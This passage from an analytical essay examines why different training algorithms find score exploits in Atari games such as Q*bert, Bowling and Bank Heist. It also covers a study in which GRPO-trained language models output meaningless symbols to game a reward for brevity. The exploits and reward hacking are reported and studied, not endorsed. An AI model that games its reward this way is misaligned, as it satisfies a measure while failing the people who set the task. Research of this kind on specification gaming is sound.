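The blinking pyramid differs in that most of the lead-up consists of completing a pyramid, which any competent player does anyway. Only the last few moves are unusual. In the table's terms, the network may lack only a few actions, which random actions could supply over a long training run. The calculation shows that action noise has almost no chance of producing long, unfamiliar sequences, but nobody has shown that either Q*bert exploit needs one.

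Parameter noise can also be used outside evolution. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) mentions methods that combine it with policy gradients. If agents find exploits because they behave consistently within an episode, these hybrids should find them too.

### Scoring the whole episode

An evolution strategy does not need to know which action earned the points. Salimans and colleagues worked out when this is an advantage by comparing how much the two kinds of gradient estimate vary from sample to sample:

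$$\mathrm{Var}[\nabla F_{PG}] \approx \mathrm{Var}[R]\;\mathrm{Var}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log p(a_t;\theta)\right]$$

$$\mathrm{Var}[\nabla F_{ES}] \approx \mathrm{Var}[R]\;\mathrm{Var}\!\left[\nabla_\theta \log p(\tilde\theta;\theta)\right]$$

Here $R$ is the episode's total reward, $T$ the number of actions and $\tilde\theta$ the altered parameters. The policy gradient (PG) adds up one nearly independent term per action, so its variance grows roughly in proportion to the episode's length. The evolution strategy draws its noise once per episode, so its variance does not depend on length. By this formula, a policy gradient has 250 times the variance over 25,000 actions that it has over 100.

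The formula assumes that single actions have little correlation with the final score and that the policy gradient uses the simplest estimator. A3C improves on that estimator because discounting and its estimate of future reward shorten the effective episode, though both can bias the result. Salimans and colleagues confirmed the prediction for evolution strategies on Pong. They let the agent choose an action every one, two, three or four frames, so the number of decisions per game varied fourfold. The agent learned about equally fast at each setting, in around 100 updates.

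Whole-episode scoring also explains why the blinking-pyramid agent wastes three lives before it starts to play properly. ChildOfCv's theory of the bug doesn't require lost lives. But an evolution strategy credits every action in a million-point episode with the full score, so a useless habit survives if it happens to accompany a successful trick.

An evolution strategy learns from a single number for the whole episode, which is a handicap once points come frequently. During the glitch the score climbs almost continuously, so DQN or A2C gets thousands of rewards to learn from. Evolution strategies have the greatest advantage when a long stretch without reward comes before the points, but in Q*bert the agent earns points for colouring cubes right up to the bug.

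### Crossing a dip in the score

A policy halfway between ordinary play and an exploit may score lower than either. If so, an algorithm that raises its score in small steps will turn back before it reaches the exploit, while a population can include some policies that are already past the low-scoring ones. Such and colleagues note that momentum, the tendency of some optimisers to keep moving in the same direction, can also carry a gradient method past them.

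Lehman and colleagues demonstrated the effect on artificial landscapes with two parameters. In one, the score rises steadily, drops to zero across a gap and then rises again. An evolution strategy with wide noise ($\sigma = 0.18$) crossed the gap because some of its samples landed beyond it. An evolution strategy with narrow noise failed to cross, as did a method that followed the slope measured at a single point. With momentum of 0.8 or more, the slope-following method also crossed, but it then also moved into an otherwise identical gap after which the score did not rise again. The evolution strategy with wide noise did not enter that gap.

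In another landscape, small peaks interrupt the climb to the highest one. An evolution strategy with $\sigma = 0.16$ passed over all the small peaks. With $\sigma = 0.048$ it moved from one to the next and got stuck on the last, and with $\sigma = 0.002$ it got stuck on the first. The noise has to be wide enough to cross a given gap, so an algorithm with a fixed $\sigma$ can cross only some gaps.

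Results from larger networks give less support to this view. In Such and colleagues' maze, the Deep GA got stuck in the same trap as DQN, and OpenAI ES did even worse. In the racing game Enduro, most of Chrabaszcz and colleagues' runs ended with a car that accelerates down the middle of the road and bounces off other cars. They thought evolution strategies had difficulty escaping such solutions.

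It is also unclear whether an agent moving from ordinary Q*bert play to either exploit would first score lower. Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe the finished policies but not the earlier ones that led to them. Replaying saved networks from the successful run would show whether the score fell before the agent found the bug.

### One jackpot among 798 offspring

Perhaps the most intuitive argument is that evolution keeps the highest-scoring offspring, so if one happens to score a million points, selection should favor it. How strongly it does so varies greatly between selection rules.

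In a space of 1.7 million dimensions, two random noise vectors are almost perpendicular, which makes it possible to calculate how closely the next step lines up with the lucky offspring's noise. An alignment of 1 means the parameters move straight towards that offspring, and 0 means the offspring has no influence on the direction.

| Selection rule | Treatment of the jackpot offspring | Alignment |
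|---|---|---|
| Canonical ES, best 50 of 798 | Gets 8.2% of the weight | 0.43 |
| OpenAI ES, ranks of all 798 | Its pair counts 0.5; a typical pair counts 0.41 | 0.06 |
| OpenAI ES in its simplest form, with raw scores | Counts 245 times as much as any other offspring | 0.99 |

The second row assumes that the offspring's mirror image ranks in the middle and that the other ranks are random. If the mirror image came last, the alignment would rise to 0.12. The third row assumes a score of 981,000 for the lucky offspring and 4,000 for each of the others.

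Ranking therefore removes nearly all of the effect that one very high score has on the update in OpenAI ES, as Salimans and colleagues intended. Canonical ES responds about seven times as strongly, because it ignores 748 of the offspring. Even so, its new parameters lie only about 8% of the way to the policy that got the high score, and the other 49 parents add noise. A single discovery is easily lost, so the algorithm has to find the exploit again in the following iterations to keep it.

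The Deep GA comes closest to the intuition. A lucky network that becomes one of the 20 parents produces, on average, about 50 of the 999 new networks. It may also survive as the elite if it does well enough in the 30 extra episodes.

A policy like the blinking-pyramid agent, which succeeded in eight of 30 games, would probably pass that test. The Deep GA's cap of 20,000 frames allows 5,000 decisions. If each of the agent's 25,000 steps was one decision, it would score about 195,000 points within that cap at its average rate. Eight successes in 30 games would add about 52,000 to the average score, more than three times the 16,673 of the best ordinary canonical player. A trick that works from only one of the 31 possible starting delays would add about 6,300, and an ordinary good player might beat it. Such and colleagues did not train the Deep GA on Q*bert, so these estimates are untested.

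If exploit discovery depended mainly on whether an algorithm keeps rare high-scoring solutions, the Deep GA should find the most bug exploits and OpenAI ES very few. Canonical ES found the known bug exploit, but with only three runs per algorithm, that is weak evidence about how the algorithms rank.

### Whether an evolution strategy is a gradient method

The contrast between evolution and reinforcement learning is less clean than it sounds. Chrabaszcz and colleagues themselves show that OpenAI ES follows the same formula as REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient algorithm. Both estimate how to increase an average score $F$ over random choices drawn from a distribution $p$:

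$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[F] = \mathbb{E}\left[F\;\nabla \log p\right]$$

REINFORCE draws actions, while OpenAI ES draws whole lists of parameters $\theta$ from a normal distribution centred on $\theta_t$. For this distribution, $\nabla \log p$ equals $(\theta - \theta_t)/\sigma^2$, which is the noise divided by $\sigma$. Averaging over the offspring then gives the OpenAI ES update.

Researchers who hold this view classify the methods differently. Such and colleagues group OpenAI ES with DQN and A3C as gradient methods and count only the genetic algorithm as gradient-free. Chrabaszcz and colleagues call OpenAI ES equivalent to a policy gradient but treat canonical ES as something else. Yet canonical ES also updates its parameters by a weighted sum of its offspring's noise, with weights that depend on rank. It differs from the basic OpenAI formula mainly in giving most offspring a weight of zero.

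Lehman and colleagues objected to the related claim that an evolution strategy merely measures the local slope by finite differences, that is, by nudging the parameters slightly and noting the change in score. A method that follows this slope tries to maximise $f(\theta)$, the score of one policy. An evolution strategy maximises $\mathbb{E}[f(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)]$, the average score of a cloud of policies around $\theta$. The best $\theta$ for the cloud can be the worst for a single policy. On a ring-shaped ridge with a hole in the middle, for example, a wide cloud scores best when its centre is at the lowest point of the hole.

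*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) replies with a short proof. It compares the evolution strategy's estimate with one that first subtracts the score of the unaltered policy, $R(\theta)$, from every offspring's score. The two estimates differ by

$$-\frac{R(\theta)}{\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{\lambda}\sigma\epsilon_i$$

which shrinks to zero as the number of offspring $\lambda$ grows, because random noise averages out. The proof is sound as far as it goes, but its finite differences use the same wide noise as the evolution strategy. Lehman and colleagues were contrasting wide noise with tiny nudges, and they agree that an evolution strategy behaves like a slope-follower when $\sigma$ is small. The two sides mean different things by finite differences.

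### Robust policies and fragile exploits

An evolution strategy maximises the average score of a cloud of parameter settings. If a policy works only with very precise parameters, most of its neighbours fail and lower that average, which counts against the view. Lehman and colleagues showed this effect with a ridge that rises as it narrows. A method that followed the slope climbed the entire ridge, while an evolution strategy with $\sigma = 0.12$ stopped early because too much of its cloud fell off the sides. Exploiting a bug that requires split-second timing seems to resemble the far end of the ridge, where the score is high but few nearby settings work.

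They found the same preference in the humanoid robot. They took ten networks each from OpenAI ES, a genetic algorithm and TRPO, all able to score about 6,000, and made 1,000 copies of each network, altered with the random noise that the evolution strategy had used in training. The evolution strategy's networks kept significantly more of their performance than the others. The genetic algorithm's networks were the most fragile, even when altered with the much smaller noise used in their own training.

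Two features of the Q*bert experiments weaken this objection. First, a rare exploit can greatly raise the offspring's average score if it earns enough points. When ordinary play scores 8,000 points and one offspring in 100 scores 981,000, the exploit more than doubles the average, although OpenAI ES cancels this effect by using ranks. Second, canonical ES selects only the best 50 of 798 offspring as parents, so an exploit that 6.3% of them can perform is enough to fill every parent's place, however badly the other 94% do.

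The finished agent failed in 22 of 30 games after small changes to the starting delay. Lehman and colleagues had left open whether policies that withstand noise in their parameters also withstand noise in the game, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues cite their own results as evidence that such policies often do not. Nobody has reported how the Q*bert network performs when its parameters change slightly, which would be the direct test. If most altered copies could still trigger the bug, a preference for robust policies would not be an obstacle to finding it.

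### The same reward with a different optimiser

Training language models allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can keep the model and the reward fixed and change only the optimiser. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about seven billion parameters. They rewarded it for short answers:

$$R = -\left|\,\mathrm{len}(y) - \mathrm{len}(s)\,\right|$$

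where $y$ is the model's answer, $s$ the shortest correct answer and len the number of characters. The reward ignores whether the answer is right. One of only two training questions was 3 + 5, with the solution "8", so any single character earned a perfect reward. This makes cheating very easy, and a model that cheats is engaging in what the field calls reward hacking, the counterpart of an exploit in a game.

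One group of models learned through an evolution strategy with 30 altered copies per iteration. The other learned through GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that samples a group of answers, here 30, and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. GRPO can include a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for KL divergence from the original model, a measure of difference that is zero when two models assign the same probabilities. Each setting had four training runs of 1,000 iterations, and the test used eight new questions.

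| Optimiser | Mean reward | KL divergence | Hacking observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | No |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.274 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.813 | No |

The rewards in the table are rescaled so that the best answers score near 1, and the averages exclude models that hacked the reward. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols when it had little or no penalty. The evolution strategy never did, even though it had no penalty.

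The search method made a difference here, as the view claims, but reinforcement learning found the exploit and the evolution strategy did not, the reverse of what happened in Q*bert. Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that noise at every word gives GRPO many chances to hit on a single symbol that earns the reward. The second is Lehman and colleagues' argument that an evolution strategy avoids a hacked solution whose neighbours score badly. Qiu and colleagues say they still lack direct evidence for their wider hypothesis about how the two methods smooth the reward.

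The first explanation would reconcile the two cases. Action noise easily finds a junk answer because it is only one or two symbols long, while parameter noise is more likely to find an exploit that depends on a consistent habit over hundreds of decisions. This explanation is a guess made after seeing both results, but an experiment could test it by varying the length of the shortest exploit while keeping everything else the same.

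The experiment is small. The table covers eight runs of the evolution strategy, and if each had a one in four chance of hacking, there would still be about a 10% chance that none of them did. The paper does not report how many GRPO runs hacked. The optimisers also differed in how the model produced its answers during training. The model always chose the most probable next word under the evolution strategy but sampled under GRPO, which gives improbable symbols more chances to appear.

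The experiment also cannot test the jackpot argument, because a reward for brevity has a ceiling and no answer can score a hundred times better than the rest. Otherwise, one extreme score among 30 could determine the direction of the update almost alone, with an alignment of 0.98, because this evolution strategy standardises scores instead of ranking them.

The abstract for the later presentation of *Evolution Strategies at Scale* at ICML, a machine-learning conference, repeats the paper's claim that evolution strategies are less susceptible to reward hacking. Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, says the revised version adds harder mathematical problems, on which the method "remains competitive" with reinforcement learning. These problems measure mathematical ability and do not replicate the paper's test for reward hacking.

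*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) criticises Qiu and colleagues for relying mostly on one dataset and for not analysing thoroughly how a model deteriorates as training continues. It reports tests on several datasets and concludes that evolution strategies make models lose earlier abilities. This matters for the conciseness result because Qiu and colleagues treated low KL divergence as a sign that the model had kept its abilities, and they measured it on eight short questions. A model can avoid junk answers to those questions and still have become much worse at other tasks.

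*Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, by Cho and Han, further complicates this view. Some experimenters had succeeded with a population of one, while others needed about 30. Cho and Han attribute this apparent disagreement about the algorithm largely to the kind of reward and how each group normalised it.

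## The view that training settings decide which exploits are found

Teams that compare algorithms on the same Atari game rarely change only the algorithm. Researchers who train DQN usually clip the rewards, end training episodes at the first lost life and discount later points. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did none of these things when they trained with evolution strategies. According to this view, such choices explain why one program finds an exploit and another misses it, and some studies credit the algorithm with differences that its settings produced.

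Settings can change scores a great deal even when the algorithm stays the same. A re-implemented version of OpenAI ES scored much higher on Q\*bert than the original, which Chrabaszcz and colleagues attribute mainly to a fixed cap on episode length. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) reports a large effect in Rainbow, a version of DQN with six improvements. The paper puts all games on one scale, where 0% is random play and 100% is the human world record. Rainbow's published scores have a median of 4.20% on this scale. The median was 2.61% when the team trained Rainbow with sticky actions, all 18 joystick actions and no signal for a lost life. This difference of 1.59 points is almost as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow under equal settings.

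That comparison changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one setting. Toromanoff and colleagues also wrote their own code and averaged scores during training, whereas the original study reported its best players' scores. Their result also concerns scores in general, not exploits. Each setting affects the two Q\*bert exploits differently, so the settings need to be examined separately.

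### How the settings differ

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) tested an algorithm called Go-Explore in *First return, then explore*. In its first phase, the algorithm saves game states, returns to promising ones and takes random actions from there, keeping the best route to each part of the game. In its second phase, it trains a neural network to reproduce and improve on these routes in a less predictable version of the game.

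| | Rewards in training | First lost life ends a training episode | Discounting | Episode cap | Randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015 version) and Rainbow | Clipped | Yes | Yes | 30 minutes for Rainbow | No sticky actions; no-op starts for DQN |
| DQN, re-run by Machado and colleagues | Clipped | No | Yes | 5 minutes | Sticky actions |
| Both evolution strategies, 2018 | Full scores, then ranked | No | No | 25,000 steps | Up to 30 no-ops |
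| Go-Explore, second phase | Scaled | No | Yes, 0.999 per decision | 400,000 frames | Sticky actions and no-ops |

A3C also discounts future rewards. The Deep GA evaluates its networks by total score, as the evolution strategies do, and caps training episodes at 20,000 frames.

### Clipped rewards

Clipping makes it easier to use one set of training parameters for many games, since a typical reward is 1 in some games and more than 1,000 in others. It also removes differences between rewards within a game. In Q\*bert, colouring a cube brings 25 points and luring Coily off the pyramid brings 500, but after clipping each counts as 1.

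This matters for the exploit in which the agent jumps off the pyramid with Coily close behind. Suppose the agent needs 125 decisions per fall, a pace that would earn it 100,000 points before the cap, and that it could instead colour a new cube every ten decisions.

| Use of 125 decisions | Points | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Luring Coily off once | 500 | 1 |
| Colouring 12 cubes | 300 | 12 |

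The fall is the better use of time without clipping but far worse with it, and would remain worse unless colouring a fresh cube took the agent more than 125 decisions, or about eight seconds. Completing the first round earns about as many points as seven falls. With clipping, it earns at least as much reward as 22 falls, because the 21 cubes give one each and the bonus gives one or more. A DQN agent could therefore find the jump by chance, learn its value correctly and still prefer to colour cubes.

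The blinking pyramid is different because it gives points so often. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report the total score but not the individual rewards. No event in the manual is worth more than 3,100 points, so a score of 981,000 requires more than 300 rewards. If the game adds 100 points at a time, the agent receives nearly 10,000 rewards. Small rewards fit better with the steadily climbing counter and with ChildOfCv's theory that the game keeps adding bonus points.

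Four ordinary rounds yield 88 clipped rewards if the game awards each bonus all at once, or 208 if it adds the bonus in steps of 100. The blinking pyramid glitch yields more in either case, so it would still be the better strategy under clipping. Clipping may explain why an algorithm did not use the jump with Coily, but it does not explain well why one would miss the glitch.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues thought that unclipped rewards also made their agents in other games focus more on high-scoring behaviour, sometimes at the expense of the game's main objective. In Space Invaders, their best agent hit every mother ship, which appears only occasionally at the top of the screen. The Alien agent that waits for new enemies while invincible could not detect when its invincibility ran out, so it kept pursuing the extra points after this had become dangerous.

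The explanation is reasonable, but it was not tested by training the same evolution strategy with clipped rewards. Despite its perfect aim at the mother ship, the Space Invaders agent averaged 2,186 points, slightly less than the 2,327 of the best OpenAI ES player, which trained under the same settings. Shooting a bonus target is also how the designers meant the game to be played.

Clipping can also produce odd behaviour. Toromanoff and colleagues found that agents in Bowling learned to avoid strikes and spares and to knock the pins down one at a time. A perfect game brings one reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1, while single pins bring many separate rewards. Because this behaviour lowers the real score, it is an exploit of the training signal and not of the game.

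In Bank Heist, Toromanoff and colleagues' agent found that bonuses reappear when it changes level, and it collected the same one repeatedly until time ran out. They saw similar loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. These agents trained with clipped rewards and sticky actions, so the usual reinforcement learning settings do not prevent all exploits. They may instead favour exploits that collect small rewards at short intervals. In Kangaroo, the agent never tries to leave the first level, and Toromanoff and colleagues suggest that clipping may worsen this problem by hiding any larger reward for leaving.

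Ecoffet and colleagues avoided the problem by scaling rewards. They multiply all the rewards in a game by

$$m = \frac{C}{\mu_V}, \qquad C = 10$$

where $\mu_V$ is the average size of the discounted future reward along the routes from the first phase. Every game then has values of about the same size, but the ratios within the game survive. Coily would still be worth 20 cubes. In Bowling, Go-Explore averaged 260 points, compared with 69 for the best earlier algorithm that its authors considered comparable. Scaling probably helped, though Go-Explore also searches in a completely different way.

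### Ending the episode at the first lost life

Under life-loss termination, the agent can collect no reward after losing a life. This can teach it to stay alive, but it also rules out any plan in which dying is useful.

Ecoffet and colleagues found such a plan in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores underground rooms full of traps. They were training a version of Go-Explore whose network has to find its own way back to places reached earlier. Losing a life does not lower the score in this game, and the agents learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return quickly to a room's entrance. They often reached the treasure room on their last life, when a bug in ALE prevents the player from advancing to the next level. The team therefore ended every episode at the first death for this game and this version of the algorithm.

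That change is the most direct evidence for the settings view, because the algorithm and the game stayed the same. Dying had been a shortcut, but the new setting made the tactic worthless because the agent would lose all its future rewards when it died.

In Q\*bert, the effect depends on whether the game registers the jump with Coily as a death:

| | Value of one cycle without clipping | Value of one cycle with clipping |
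|---|---|---|
| Episode continues after the jump | 500, and the agent can repeat it | 1, and the agent can repeat it |
| Episode ends at the jump | 500 at most, once | 1 at most, once |

In the second row the agent might even get nothing, because Coily falls after the character does and the points could arrive too late.

Based on the evidence, the exploit belongs in the first row. The game does not seem to count the jump as a lost life, so training software that relies on the game's life counter registers no death and continues the episode. Ending episodes when a life is lost would therefore not interrupt the exploit once the agent has learned it.

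Early termination would still make the exploit harder to learn. An agent that jumps when Coily is too far away loses a life. With four lives and no early termination, it can fail three times and keep playing. If the first failure ends the episode, the agent has a strong reason to avoid the edge before the trick has ever worked.

The blinking-pyramid agent lost three lives before completing the first round. Early termination would separate those deaths from the later points, so an algorithm could not learn that route as a single plan. But if ChildOfCv's theory is right, the deaths are unnecessary, and an agent could in principle trigger the bug on its first life.

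Machado and colleagues recommend ending training episodes only when the game is over. They wanted to keep game-specific information out of the tests, and they cite evidence that ending episodes when a life is lost can harm performance. Their recommendation also gives agents more opportunity to learn strategies that sacrifice lives.

### Discounted points

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 decisions away keeps

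$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$$

of its value, or about 0.7%. At 15 decisions per second, this is only 33 seconds of play. With the factor of 0.999 that Ecoffet and colleagues used in the second phase of Go-Explore, the same reward keeps about 61%.

Discounting also limits the value of repetition. If the agent lures Coily off the pyramid every 125 decisions, each fall counts for 28% of the one before it. At the moment of a fall, that fall and all later ones together are worth

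$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.99^{125}} \approx 1.4$$

falls. An evolution strategy that lets the agent make 200 falls in an episode counts all 200. This difference disappears if the agent has nothing better to do with its time, because discounting reduces the value of every alternative too. But it means that an algorithm with a factor of 0.99 gives an exploit little credit for being repeatable.

The agent gained about 39 points per decision on average while the pyramid blinked. If this continued indefinitely, the discounted value at the start of the glitch would be 39 / (1 − 0.99) = 3,900 points. The discounted value 500 decisions earlier would be 26 points, about as much as one cube gives. An evolution strategy would count the episode's full score of nearly a million points.

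Ordinary play already takes an agent to the end of the pyramid, however, so it doesn't need to plan for the glitch 500 decisions ahead. The few unusual moves come shortly before the large gain in points, so discounting hardly affects their value at that stage. Like clipping, discounting can greatly reduce the value of the points to the agent without reducing it to zero.

### Time limits and counters that wrap

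The score an agent can gain from a repeatable exploit depends on how long it may play. Toromanoff and colleagues note that in easy games, where the agent never dies, the score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed, so a 30-minute cap gives about six times the score of a five-minute cap. In Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore agents that used extra information about the game averaged 1.7 million points within the default limit of 400,000 frames in OpenAI Gym, a common interface to ALE. Without the limit, one of them frequently passed 40 million, after the equivalent of 58 hours of play.

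Long episodes also expose a fault in how ALE calculates rewards. Toromanoff and colleagues found that the recorded score in Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender drops back to zero at one million, which ALE treats as a reward of about −1,000,000. Their first Asterix agent seemed to collapse to random scores between zero and a million, although it was playing almost perfectly. They advise researchers to ignore any reward below −1,000, because none of the 61 games they tested has a real penalty that large. Ecoffet and colleagues found and fixed the same fault in Montezuma's Revenge.

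The effect of the drop depends on whether rewards are clipped. A DQN agent with clipped rewards receives −1 for the drop, the same as for any small penalty, and can make up for it with the next reward. An evolution strategy that adds up unclipped rewards loses the whole million, so it might discard an excellent player whose game ended just after the counter wrapped.

The Q\*bert counter seems to have the same limit. The first phase of Go-Explore averaged 999,975 points on the game over five runs. All the point values in the manual are multiples of 25, so 999,975 is the highest possible score below one million, and all five runs must have reached it. Seven other games also have averages between 996,000 and one million. This suggests that ALE reads six digits of the Q\*bert score, although the screen shows only five.

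The canonical ES agent's successful games ended about 19,000 points below this limit. At its average scoring rate, the agent would have reached the limit in roughly 490 more decisions, or half a minute. The 400,000-frame cap is four times as long as the 25,000-decision cap, so under it the same behaviour could have wrapped the counter several times and ended with almost any recorded score. Chrabaszcz and colleagues' clean result may therefore be partly due to a lucky choice of cap.

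Ecoffet and colleagues do not describe how Go-Explore played Q\*bert, so it is unclear how it earned its million points. To reach that score within 400,000 frames by ordinary play, it would have to complete a round worth 3,625 points about every 24 seconds. That pace is not obviously impossible for a program that can return to a saved state after every mistake, so the score alone does not prove that it used a bug.

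### Unreliable joysticks

The first phase of Go-Explore also had the advantage of playing a fully predictable version of Q\*bert. Ecoffet and colleagues collected scores from 23 algorithms and variants that other researchers had tested with sticky actions, which make the game less predictable. The best of them averaged 26,172 in Q\*bert, far below Go-Explore's score. But those algorithms also could not save and restore game states, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference was due to sticky actions.

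Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions because no-op starts leave the rest of the game predictable. They mention Q\*bert as a game in which an agent can exploit bugs through a perfectly timed sequence of actions, citing a personal communication from the researcher Ziyu Wang. Their 2017 paper predates the preprint on canonical ES, but they do not identify the bugs or the algorithm that found them.

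Under their proposal, the emulator ignores a newly chosen action with a probability of 25% and repeats the old one for another frame. It then draws again at the next frame. The chance that a new action takes effect exactly $k$ frames late is

$$P(k) = 0.75 \times 0.25^{k}$$

so 75% of changes happen on time, 19% happen one frame late and 5% two frames late. Repeating the same action causes no difficulty, because the old and new actions are identical.

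If a trick requires ten changes of action and every one has to happen in the right frame, it succeeds with a probability of $0.75^{10}$, or 5.6%. The figure rises quickly if the trick allows some delay:

| Longest delay the trick allows | One change succeeds | Ten changes succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 5.6% |
| 1 frame | 93.8% | 52% |
| 2 frames | 98.4% | 85% |
| 3 frames | 99.6% | 96% |

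Sticky actions therefore do serious damage only to exploits that require timing accurate to within a frame or two. The jump with Coily probably isn't one of these, since FujiSkunk says human players can make it work every time. The blinking pyramid is harder to classify. A human reproduced it on a console, which suggests that it tolerates some imprecision in timing, but the canonical agent often failed when the starting delay was different.

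Machado and colleagues tested the effect on complete algorithms. The average score of their Brute, which memorises successful action sequences, fell from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders. DQN's average fell only from 3,501 to 3,123 in Asterix and rose slightly, from 673 to 687, in Space Invaders. The emulator delayed both algorithms' actions in the same way, but DQN could react to what was on the screen.

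A very unreliable exploit might still be worth learning. If the blinking pyramid worked in 5.6% of games, and brought 981,000 points when it did and 2,100 when it did not, it would average about 57,000 points, compared with 16,673 for the best ordinary canonical player. But an evolution strategy would have trouble detecting this advantage because it tests each offspring in a single game. An offspring capable of the trick would perform it in only about one game in 18, so it would usually score worse than its competitors.

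Random actions in the final evaluation can have a similar effect. Machado and colleagues point out that researchers often let trained agents keep taking occasional random actions because this tends to improve results. If each decision has a 5% chance of being random, a sequence of ten has only a 60% chance of containing no random actions. An agent that has learned a precisely timed exploit could therefore perform it less often in the published results than it would without random actions.

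Machado and colleagues built sticky actions into a new version of ALE and recommended them for both training and evaluation. Ecoffet and colleagues found that many recent studies still relied on no-op starts, so they used both methods together to make their tests at least as difficult as anyone else's.

### Different results under identical settings

Training settings cannot explain the large differences between runs that share them. The three canonical ES runs in Q\*bert had the same rewards, cap, starting delays and number of parents, yet only one found the million-point bug. In Pong, where the highest possible score is 21, three canonical runs averaged 21, 11.2 and −9.8. Chrabaszcz and colleagues observed that runs that differ only in their random starting points often reach very different scores.

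A supporter of the settings view can answer that settings determine how likely an exploit is to be found, and that chance determines whether a particular run finds it. For example, clipping might reduce the probability of learning the jump with Coily from one in three to one in a hundred, and a few failed runs would be compatible with either number. This version is more plausible but harder to test, because three failed runs are only weak evidence that the settings prevent an exploit, even though one successful run is enough to show that they allow it.

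Algorithms can also differ under equal settings. Toromanoff and colleagues compared Rainbow with Rainbow-IQN, which changes how the network predicts the range of possible future rewards. In Asteroids, Rainbow-IQN learned to play indefinitely in all five training runs, while Rainbow never did in five. The team chose games for repeated runs partly because the first results differed, so only the other four runs of each algorithm count as new evidence. If the algorithms were equally capable, four successes among those eight runs would all belong to Rainbow-IQN only once in 70 cases. The result is less surprising because Asteroids was one of 14 games with repeated runs, but it is still hard to attribute to settings.

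The distinction between algorithm and settings is also not always clear. An evolution strategy that ranks its offspring needs neither reward clipping nor a discount factor. DQN uses both to make learning more stable, so one could reasonably count them as part of the algorithm. If DQN worked only with clipped rewards, it would make little sense to attribute a missed exploit to clipping rather than to DQN.

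Reward clipping, at least, can be separated from policy-gradient training. In its second phase, Go-Explore trains its network with PPO, a policy-gradient method related to A3C, using scaled rewards, so large rewards remain larger than small ones. Its results in 11 difficult games show that a policy-gradient method can learn without clipping, although Go-Explore had good routes to learn from, which makes training easier than starting from nothing.

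## The view that the game decides and algorithms share exploits

Toromanoff's and Ecoffet's teams used different algorithms and training settings, yet both teams' agents scored points in ways the games' designers probably had not planned. One explanation is that exploits come from the games themselves. If a game's fixed rules award more points for an odd behaviour than for ordinary play, any algorithm that is good at raising the score should adopt that behaviour once it finds it. The search method and settings would then affect only how soon this happens.

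A supporter of this view can dismiss any counterexample by saying that the algorithm was too weak to find the exploit. Testing the view therefore requires a separate measure of the algorithm's strength. For example, one could check whether an algorithm misses an exploit in a game it otherwise plays well, or misses it even after reaching the place where the exploit begins.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) provides the broadest case for the view. It collects 32 anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms that surprised the researchers who ran them. Chrabaszcz and Hutter are among the co-authors. In some anecdotes, the algorithm maximised the measure a researcher had written down, which turned out not to be what the researcher wanted. In others, it found and used bugs that nobody had noticed. The abstract suggests that such surprises "may indeed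 be a universal property of all complex evolving systems".

Neither kind of story depends on mutation or selection. A badly chosen measure of success should mislead DQN as easily as a genetic algorithm. But the collection covers only evolutionary algorithms, so it can't show that other kinds of algorithm would have found the same tricks. That requires cases where different kinds of algorithm played the same game.

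### Breakout and Space Invaders

In Breakout, both DQN and canonical ES learned to open a hole in the wall and send the ball through it. The two algorithms search differently and used different training settings, but the tunnel helps both score points because the ball bounces around behind the wall and breaks many bricks before the agent has to hit it again.

The Breakout tunnel is probably better described as clever play than as an exploit, since the aim of the game is to break bricks and the tunnel is a fast way to do so. It is also easy to learn gradually, because an agent that aims more often at one side of the wall earns points for each brick it breaks. Two algorithms found the tunnel, but that doesn't mean both would find a bug that has no rewards leading up to it.

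A similar trick in Space Invaders is to shoot a slit through the player's own defensive barriers and attack from behind it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) studied whether a human overseer could stop agents from taking forbidden actions, and they forbade shooting the barriers. They noted that their Double DQN agent did not appear to use the slit anyway, and that the ban did not harm its performance.

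This is one of the few published reports of an agent missing a known trick, but it is only a brief remark. The agent trained for just 2.5 million steps, or 10 million game frames, while many Atari experiments use 200 million frames, so it might have found the slit with more training.

### Eight games with score exploits

Saunders and colleagues also describe an exploit in Road Runner, and cite an earlier paper, *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016), as evidence that deep reinforcement learning agents are known to find it. The earlier paper's appendix sorts Atari games by how hard they are to explore. Easy games are those in which an agent can reach a high score with simple exploration such as an ε-greedy rule. The appendix divides them by whether such an agent finds a "score exploit", meaning that it maximises the score without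 achieving the game's stated objective.

Eight games have one: Beam Rider, Kangaroo, Krull, Kung-Fu Master, Road Runner, Seaquest, Tutankham and Up 'n Down. The appendix does not describe what the agents did in any of them.

Bellemare and colleagues looked for score exploits only among the games they classed as easy, and they classed Q\*bert as hard. Its absence from the list is therefore not evidence that agents failed to find its bugs. They also classed Bank Heist as hard, and Toromanoff's agent later found a scoring loop in it.

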